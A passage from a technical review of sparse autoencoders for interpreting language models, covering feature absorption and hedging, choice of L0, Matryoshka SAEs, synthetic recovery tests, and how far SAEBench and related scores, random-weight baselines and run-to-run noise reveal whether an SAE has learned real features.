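| "Short" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 0 | 1 |

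On "short", the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁), which equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ. The sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises, and at δ = 1 only one latent is active. In this proof, the second decoder direction can grow longer than one, which many SAEs don't allow. If its length stays at one, the sum still falls from 2 to 1.41.

A TopK or BatchTopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it limits the number of active latents, and absorption frees room for another latent within that limit. The researchers trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 synthetic features, one of which occurred only with another, and found clear absorption. The frequencies they used give an average of 2.14 active features per input, slightly more than the average of two latents the SAE could use.

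Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on language models. In a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It didn't fire on "short", but latent 1085 did. To estimate the direction of the model's own "starts with S" feature, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled activations. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it made up for this by firing about five times as strongly. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", switching off latent 1085 hurt its performance far more than switching off any other latent. This effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, so the model had been using that direction.

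They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some L1 and TopK SAEs of their own. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place.

Absorption can also be partial, and then it looks like shrinkage. In a synthetic test where the general feature varied in strength, a general feature of strength 1.00 activated its latent at 1.00 when it occurred alone but at only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. The specific latent supplied the missing 0.78, so the reconstruction was accurate. Refitting the activations would not reveal this error, because almost no reconstruction error is left to reduce.

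### Feature hedging

Narrower dictionaries have less absorption, but an SAE with fewer latents than the model has features tends to mix several features into each latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that squared error alone can cause this mixing if the features are correlated.

Suppose an SAE with a single latent is trained on data with two features of strength 1 at right angles. The first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. If the latent points at the first feature, it reconstructs that feature perfectly and always misses the second, so the average squared error is 0.10. If it tilts 17° towards the second feature, it reconstructs neither perfectly, but the average error falls to 0.07. Training therefore moves the latent towards the tilted direction, which matches neither feature.

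If the features occur together less often than they would by chance, the latent learns a *negative* amount of the second feature. The centring bias c adds a little of the second feature to every reconstruction, to account for how often it occurs. This is too much when the first feature is active, so the latent subtracts some of it.

A strong L1 penalty prevented mixing when the features had a weak positive correlation, because a latent that includes some of the second feature fires slightly more often, which increases the penalty. This may be why BatchTopK SAEs seemed to have more hedging than L1 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The penalty didn't help when one feature implied the other or when the features were negatively correlated.

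Researchers can't observe hedging directly in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured it indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new latents then learned, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. To allow for noise, they subtracted the shift along 64 random directions, and they compared the result with a copy of the SAE trained for equally long without new latents. They found by far the most hedging in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still found some at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

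Widening the dictionary therefore reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and narrowing it does the opposite. Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but a correlation is enough for hedging.

### Choosing L0

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still learn mixtures of features if too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this on synthetic data with 50 features at right angles to each other, with an average of 11 active per input. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures, because the SAE had more active latents than it needed and could combine them in several ways.

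The researchers then built an SAE from the 50 correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. On the usual plot of reconstruction against L0, the correct dictionary would look much worse than the incorrect one. Even an L0 slightly below the average number of active features caused mixing. In a smaller test with an average of two active features, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

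An L0 that is too low early in training can cause errors that persist after it is corrected. Many latents stayed wrong when the researchers raised L0 gradually from 2 to the correct value of 11, but the SAE learned the correct features when they lowered it from 20 to 11. This agrees with the earlier evidence that dictionaries trained with a light L1 penalty can work well even with more sparsity imposed afterwards.

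The right L0 for a language model is unknown, but there is a rough way to detect one that is too low. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more. In the synthetic data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to predict labels also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may often mix features.

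The estimate of 200 is imprecise. On one layer of Gemma, the overlap stayed close to its minimum over a wide range of L0. A single correct value may not exist, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once. Their largest SAE had 65,536 latents. Training also required the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

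loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

They also used the AuxK term for dead latents.

Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later, so the smallest reconstruction doesn't include the "short" latent. On the token "short", that reconstruction has a squared error of 1 if "starts with S" fires, because one feature is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because both are. Absorption therefore increases the loss, even though it would leave the full reconstruction unchanged.

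On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the nested SAE did much better than a BatchTopK SAE on the first-letter test but slightly worse on reconstruction:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The spliced model's loss was about the same for both designs at higher L0. Bussmann and colleagues expected the nested design's lower explained variance, because absorption is one way an ordinary SAE achieves better reconstruction. Anyone choosing between these two SAEs by explained variance would pick the one with ten times as much absorption. The nested design took about 50% longer to train.

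It also has more hedging, because each inner dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues reduced this in a language model by giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the loss. Absorption removes some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder row, while hedging adds some, so the two can cancel. With one general and three specific synthetic features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction gave an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, several scores were best when each dictionary had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. But one set of weights can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

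*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run or at a different L0.

### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether common SAE designs recover features when the width and L0 are set correctly. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

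| Feature frequencies | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 43% | 7–9% |
| Equal | 99.9% | Almost none |

With varied frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reveal that TopK had recovered around five times as many features as the others. With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67%. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent of the BatchTopK SAE.

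The result for varied frequencies makes more sense given that almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times that any feature is active, while the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss that half completely and lose almost no explained variance, even though a rare feature may matter a great deal to someone looking for it.

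Rarity can't explain the result when all features were equally frequent. The three designs found almost none of the features, although TopK found nearly all of them from the same data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it strictly limits how many latents can be active for each input, which allows fewer other solutions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their generator produces each activation in four steps:

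1. It draws one random number per feature, with correlations between them, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. Each threshold depends on how common the feature should be.
2. It gives each active feature a random strength, with an average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is active, and its strength rises and falls with the general feature's. Two features directly below the same general one can't be active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
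4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents because the researchers assume that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are features.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions but were poor at recovering features. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next.

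Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more. The other designs explained less variance as a result, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its latents matched the features less well. This is probably because a more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

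Removing L1 didn't always help either. When feature strengths varied more, the decoder directions of plain L1 SAEs matched the true features better than those of any other design.

The researchers also tested how well each latent detects the feature it matches best. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an advantage because they trained on labels. Still, their score shows that the activations contained enough information to detect the features almost perfectly, and that the SAEs didn't make full use of it. (Chanin later used the same generator to audit benchmark scores.)

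### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Many of these tests count a feature as found if some decoder direction points the same way. But the encoder decides when a latent fires, so a matching latent can fail to fire when the feature is present. Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* paired each of the toy model's 22 stored features with the latent whose decoder direction was closest, then presented the feature alone 500 times and recorded whether the latent fired. In the TopK SAE, two of the matching latents did not fire.

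He tested a good TopK SAE, with k = 4, and a deliberately poor one, with k = 13. The results changed when he retrained both with software settings that make every run on the same system identical:

| SAE | Run | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Matched latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | First | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| k = 4 | Rerun | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| k = 13 | First | About 11% | 17 of 22 |
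| k = 13 | Rerun | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

Most of the 17 latents in the figure of 17 out of 22, or 77%, were poor matches to begin with, so it is not surprising that they did not activate. The paper's abstract describes these as features that had passed the usual test of a cosine of 0.90, but only about 11% of features passed that test in SAEs of this kind. For the rerun, Bal counted only the features that had passed. The share that passed in the poor SAE also rose from about 11% to 82%, far more than it had varied between the original training runs. Bal notes that the new settings led to different weights, but this doesn't explain such a large change, so neither figure for this SAE is a reliable estimate.

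The five silent latents in the rerun are stronger evidence, because their cosines were between 0.986 and 0.9998. All five come from the pairs of opposite features described earlier, in which one latent is matched to both features but can fire for only one. In the SAE with k = 4, for example, one latent fired every time feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, which points in almost exactly the opposite direction (cosine −0.9998). Bal's matching test ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counted this latent as an almost perfect match for both features.

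A test that kept the sign would have rejected the match with feature 8. Korznikov and colleagues' test keeps it, so opposite pairs can't inflate their recovery figures. The latent's direction still carries information about feature 8, however. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, feature 8 appeared in the toy model's output, with very little effect on other features. One can therefore use this latent to produce feature 8 but not to detect it. Better training wouldn't necessarily help, because the SAE had learned the shared direction almost perfectly.

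### Do these results apply to language models?

Real activations may differ from synthetic ones in ways that matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real features may not be single directions, that real correlations are more complex than theirs, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap. They argue that their data are a best case for SAEs because every feature is a direction by construction. If SAEs fail on these data, the cause can't be that the features aren't single directions.

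That reply is correct but incomplete, because synthetic data can be easier than real data in one respect and harder in another. Korznikov and colleagues packed their features very tightly. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour. In SynthSAEBench the figure is 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce a similar value in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The designs that failed on the tightly packed data might therefore do better on a real model.

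The recovery percentages and the rankings of SAE designs therefore don't apply outside the synthetic tests. The percentages vary even between those tests, and TopK's recovery went from 43% to 99.9% when only the frequencies changed. The rankings also differ between tests. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered few features in one test, but they had the best latents in the other, where the data contained the kind of hierarchy they are meant to handle.

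The main conclusion still holds, because it needs only a counterexample. SAEs with the same explained variance can recover very different shares of the features, and a correct dictionary can have a higher reconstruction error than a wrong one. Inferring from a good reconstruction that an SAE has found a language model's features therefore requires further reason to think that these cases don't occur with real activations.

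Game-playing models are a middle case between synthetic data and language, because the activations come from a trained network but researchers know the position on the board. In their 2024 work on chess and Othello, Karvonen and colleagues found the best F1 score that any single latent achieved for each fact about the board, then averaged these scores to get a measure called coverage. Their SAEs reached 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. The networks clearly held the information, but most of these facts had no latent of their own in the SAEs. The low score may be partly due to the researchers' choice of facts, since the networks may divide up the board differently.

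In language models, the evidence is strongest for absorption, because whether a word starts with S can be checked directly and researchers confirmed that the absorbing latent affected the model's answer. The evidence for hedging and for a badly chosen L0 is more indirect, since it comes from shifts and overlaps in decoder directions that could have other causes.

There is very little evidence about silent latents in language models. Bal tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. The test estimated each concept's direction from a few example prompts and lowered the cosine similarity required for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired when its concept was present.

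## What do interpretability and benchmark scores reward?

Since accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found a model's features, researchers also score the latents. They test whether people could describe a latent, whether it tracks a known concept, and whether changing it has the expected effect on the model's output. But SAEs with partly random weights can score well on several of these tests, and a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one common measure.

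### The measures in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs reported little beyond reconstruction at a given L0. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The benchmark has eight measures, including loss recovered, the automated interpretability score, absorption and unlearning. The unlearning measure tests whether suppressing latents that fire on biology texts makes the model worse at biology without harming its other knowledge. The remaining four also test latents against concepts chosen in advance.

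**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as French text. Researchers pick the k latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and a high score with k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the concept well.

**Causal editing** uses a test called RAVEL. Researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent activations to copy from Tokyo to Paris. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language Parisians speak with "French". The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for leaving the other facts unchanged.

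**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a profession classifier trained on biased data, in which everyone in one profession is male and everyone in the other is female, so the classifier relies partly on gender. Researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one that this closes. If accuracy rises from 60% to 69% and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.3.

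**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. Researchers zero the latents that matter most to one classifier and compare its drop in accuracy with the average drop for the others. If its accuracy falls by 12 percentage points and the others' by an average of 3, the score is 0.09.

### Different measures, different winners

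Among SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Gated SAEs scored better than p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. Plain L1 SAEs scored worst on loss recovered, but at an L0 above 200 they scored best on single-latent sparse probing.

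Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and interpretability for every design. But it also worsened absorption (only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs) and lowered the SCR score for most of the other designs.

The best L0 also depends on the measure. A low L0 often helped interpretability, while RAVEL and TPP scores were better with an L0 above 400, far higher than most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They chose not to combine the measures into one score because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide these trade-offs.

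Some rankings also differed between language models. The Matryoshka design's advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups only weakly.

A high score may not even require the model to represent the concept. Shi and colleagues point to an example from the 2024 work on chess. At the first layer, linear probes recovered little information about the board, but SAE latents scored 0.52 on reconstructing it. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent check in the benchmarks for language models.

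### SAEs with random parts

If a score measures what an SAE has learned about a model's features, an SAE that can't learn properly should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing part of each SAE at random values and training the rest as usual on 500 million tokens. They used three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay random, and the encoder learns.
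- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
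|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on editing and 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. They got similar results with TopK SAEs, the design that had recovered the most features in their synthetic data.

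The evidence is weaker than it looks from the three pairs of numbers, because the probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder nearly matches full training on probing but scores only 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on editing but scores only 0.66 on probing. Across all tested layers and models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

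Using five latents instead of one increased full training's lead over the best baseline in five of six comparisons. With five latents, the lead ranged from 3% to 8%. This suggests that trained latents are somewhat more useful in combination than random ones, even when the best single latents are about equally good.

The editing result also depends on the layer. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5, because it would always fail to change the target fact but leave the others alone. The scores at these layers are close together mainly because editing barely worked with any of the SAEs.

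### How random are the baselines?

Freezing the decoder is a weak test for some of these scores because they don't use the decoder at all. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. He also tested an SAE with random weights throughout and a threshold set to give the same L0:

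| SAE | Probing, 5 latents | Interpretability | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling left the probing and interpretability scores unchanged, since both depend only on when and how strongly latents fire. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore do well on both scores by training its encoder. The frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline here, and it did noticeably worse. In its BatchTopK version, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing would give 0.5.

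The SAE with random weights scored clearly lower than the trained one, so training does improve these scores. But its probing score of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for a modest success. Among thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no", so the trained SAE's 0.790 is less impressive than it looks.

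The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any latent can reach a given feature. That is correct for an arbitrary feature direction, but a latent can turn a long way towards a feature without reaching it.

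They also tried stricter limits, including one that kept each latent's decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction. Under that limit, a latent can reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its start. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The editing and probing scores therefore depend little on whether the decoder directions match features closely, which supports the paper's conclusion even though the baselines aren't fully random.

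Ordinary training may not move the directions very far either. After 5% of training, most decoder directions in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to their random starting points, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

### A test that separates trained from random directions

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task for which other researchers had already studied GPT-2 small's mechanism in detail. The model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and should continue with "Anna". The three attributes that matter are the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

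Their test starts with the activations for two sentences that differ in one attribute. An algorithm brings the first activation as close as possible to the second by removing latents active in the first and adding latents active in the second, up to a total of k. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does with the full second activation. Nobody has to interpret the latents, and the algorithm can choose different ones for each sentence.

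For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from labelled sentences, with one direction for each value of each attribute. Each direction was the average activation for that value minus the overall average. Swapping a single direction in this dictionary gave the right prediction more than 80% of the time.

Editing two to six latents in SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name. SAEs with frozen random decoders, trained on the same sentences, did much worse. The test therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones, which RAVEL did not do for the soft-frozen decoder. This may be partly because the test limits the number of latents that can be edited. Combining many random directions can produce almost any change in an activation, but combining only four usually can't.

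This result is less encouraging for SAEs trained on general text, the usual training data. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments, these SAEs did no better than the frozen ones trained on the task. The researchers often had to edit 32 or more latents in them to get a noticeable effect, and the edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the frozen SAEs were trained on the right kind of sentence. The researchers also didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively.

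All these SAEs had an L1 penalty, so shrinkage may have made the edits weaker. If a latent fires at 1.8 for a feature of strength 2, removing the latent leaves 0.2 of the feature in the activation. Later in 2024, Makelov reported in a workshop paper that SAEs can match directions built from labels at steering the model on this task, so the weak control in these experiments may not be a general limit of SAEs.

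The researchers also found that an SAE can miss something the model uses just because another signal is slightly stronger. At one attention head, the repeated and non-repeated names had about the same effect on the output, but the directions for the non-repeated names were a little longer. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned latents for many of the non-repeated names and few of the repeated ones. When the researchers weakened the signal for the non-repeated names, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated ones.

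### Noise between runs

Scores can differ even when the SAE doesn't. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The table includes sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five:

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
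| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is the gap that two SAEs, each scored once, must exceed before one can be 95% confident that the gap isn't noise. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2·s. With s estimated from only five runs, the 95% cut-off is 2.78 standard deviations, so the smallest reliable difference is

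2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose two SAEs score 0.35 and 0.42 on SCR with 500 latents. The standard deviation is 0.022, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.086, and the gap of 0.07 could easily be noise. If a researcher scores each SAE three times and compares the averages, Chanin's formula becomes 2.78 × √(2/3) × s, or about 2.27s. The smallest reliable difference falls to 0.050, and a gap of 0.07 is now large enough. (The paper gives a multiplier of about 1.6 for three runs, which doesn't match its own formula.)

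The same reasoning applies to the interpretability scores of 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for partly random ones. Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 comes from samples of 1,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents in a single run, and a sample a fifth as large has about √5 times as much noise. That implies a standard deviation of 0.009 and a smallest reliable difference of 0.035. This estimate is rough because the two versions of the test differ, but it suggests that the gap of 0.03 was too small to tell the SAEs apart.

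These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring a finished SAE. Training the same design again from a different random start adds more.

### Scores that prefer worse SAEs

SCR and TPP are noisy and, more seriously, can fall as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the usual setting of ten latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs, in one case by about 0.1 over the run.

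Chanin then tested the measures on the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect dictionary, which contained the 4,096 most common features and gave each one the correct activation. Eleven of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary on SCR with ten latents.

On these data, SCR with ten latents partly tracked how well the decoder directions matched the true features, with a rank correlation of +0.65. But this correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the synthetic data. For SCR with 500 latents it was −0.64, so SAEs with better directions tended to get lower scores. TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with the match (−0.03).

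One plausible explanation for the SCR result is that the test removes a fixed number of latents. If a dictionary has exactly one latent for gender, zeroing ten latents also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. A worse dictionary that spreads gender over ten latents wouldn't have this problem.

Sparse probing scores reflected the quality of the directions better, with correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 on tasks that combined several features. But accuracy reached a ceiling on single features, which almost every SAE could identify with over 99% accuracy using 16 latents, although the average cosine similarity between latents and their matching features varied from 0.56 to 0.79.

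Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which the Matryoshka design did best in SAEBench. Shi and colleagues note that the design still has the advantage on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, and on RAVEL, which passed the checks Chanin could run. He couldn't check RAVEL or the interpretability score against known features, because RAVEL requires a real language model and the interpretability score requires real text. RAVEL is among the least noisy measures, but the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 on it, which is a reason to doubt that RAVEL measures the quality of the latents.

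### Comparing similar SAEs

Papers on SAE design often compare small variations on one design, which are harder to tell apart than different designs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the versions more clearly than chance would. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents.

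On several other measures, including SCR with ten latents, a different version scored best from each of the three starting points. A researcher who had trained each version only once would have picked the best one mostly by luck. The measures also hardly agreed with one another. Their average rank correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs.

If the four versions represent the model's features about equally well, a good measure of feature quality shouldn't separate them, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the 27 other measures. But these measures can't support a claim that a small design change is an improvement unless researchers train each version several times and find a consistent difference.

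### Do interpretable latents steer better?

Two interpretability scores can agree without either being valid. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) replaced the language-model judge with pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. Their score is high if at least one latent responds very differently to the two stories and at least one responds unusually strongly or weakly to that subject. Across 48 SAEs, the score's rank correlation with SAEBench's interpretability score was 0.55. The correlation rose to 0.71 when they subtracted a penalty from their score for having more active latents.

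They chose the penalty size to maximise this agreement, so the higher figure is weak evidence that their score is valid. The increase does suggest that SAEBench's interpretability score partly rewards a low L0, as Karvonen and colleagues also found.

A more practical test is whether the score predicts how useful the latents are. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations to make the model write about a concept. They trained 90 SAEs across five designs, six levels of L0 and three language models. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

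SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This means that in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The relationship also depended on sparsity:

| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation between interpretability and steering |
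|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is statistically significant. Interpretability may therefore be a reasonable guide to steering for very sparse SAEs, but there is little evidence of this for the rest.

Average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues raised them to between 0.29 and 0.40 by selecting latents that strongly changed how confident the model was in its most likely next tokens. This partly answers the claim that SAEs are poor at steering, because it suggests that a typical latent steers badly but some do much better. The gain may be somewhat inflated, since they formed several groups of latents, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best one for each SAE.

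They also report that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But this is interpretability's correlation with the percentage improvement from selecting latents, not with the steering score itself. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement. The result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best.

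### Simpler methods on practical tasks

Comparing SAEs with each other doesn't show whether anyone should use one. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, which they kept in order to cover a wide range of abilities.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared how well SAEs and other methods steer a model and detect concepts in text. The other methods included prompting, fine-tuning, linear probes and a direction found by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAE methods were not competitive in the settings tested. The low steering scores above were calculated with AxBench's scoring method.

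Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers in four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in all four conditions, though they did better on some individual datasets. Adding SAE latents to a set of other methods didn't consistently help either. SAEs might have been expected to help in these conditions, because a classifier that can choose from a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns.

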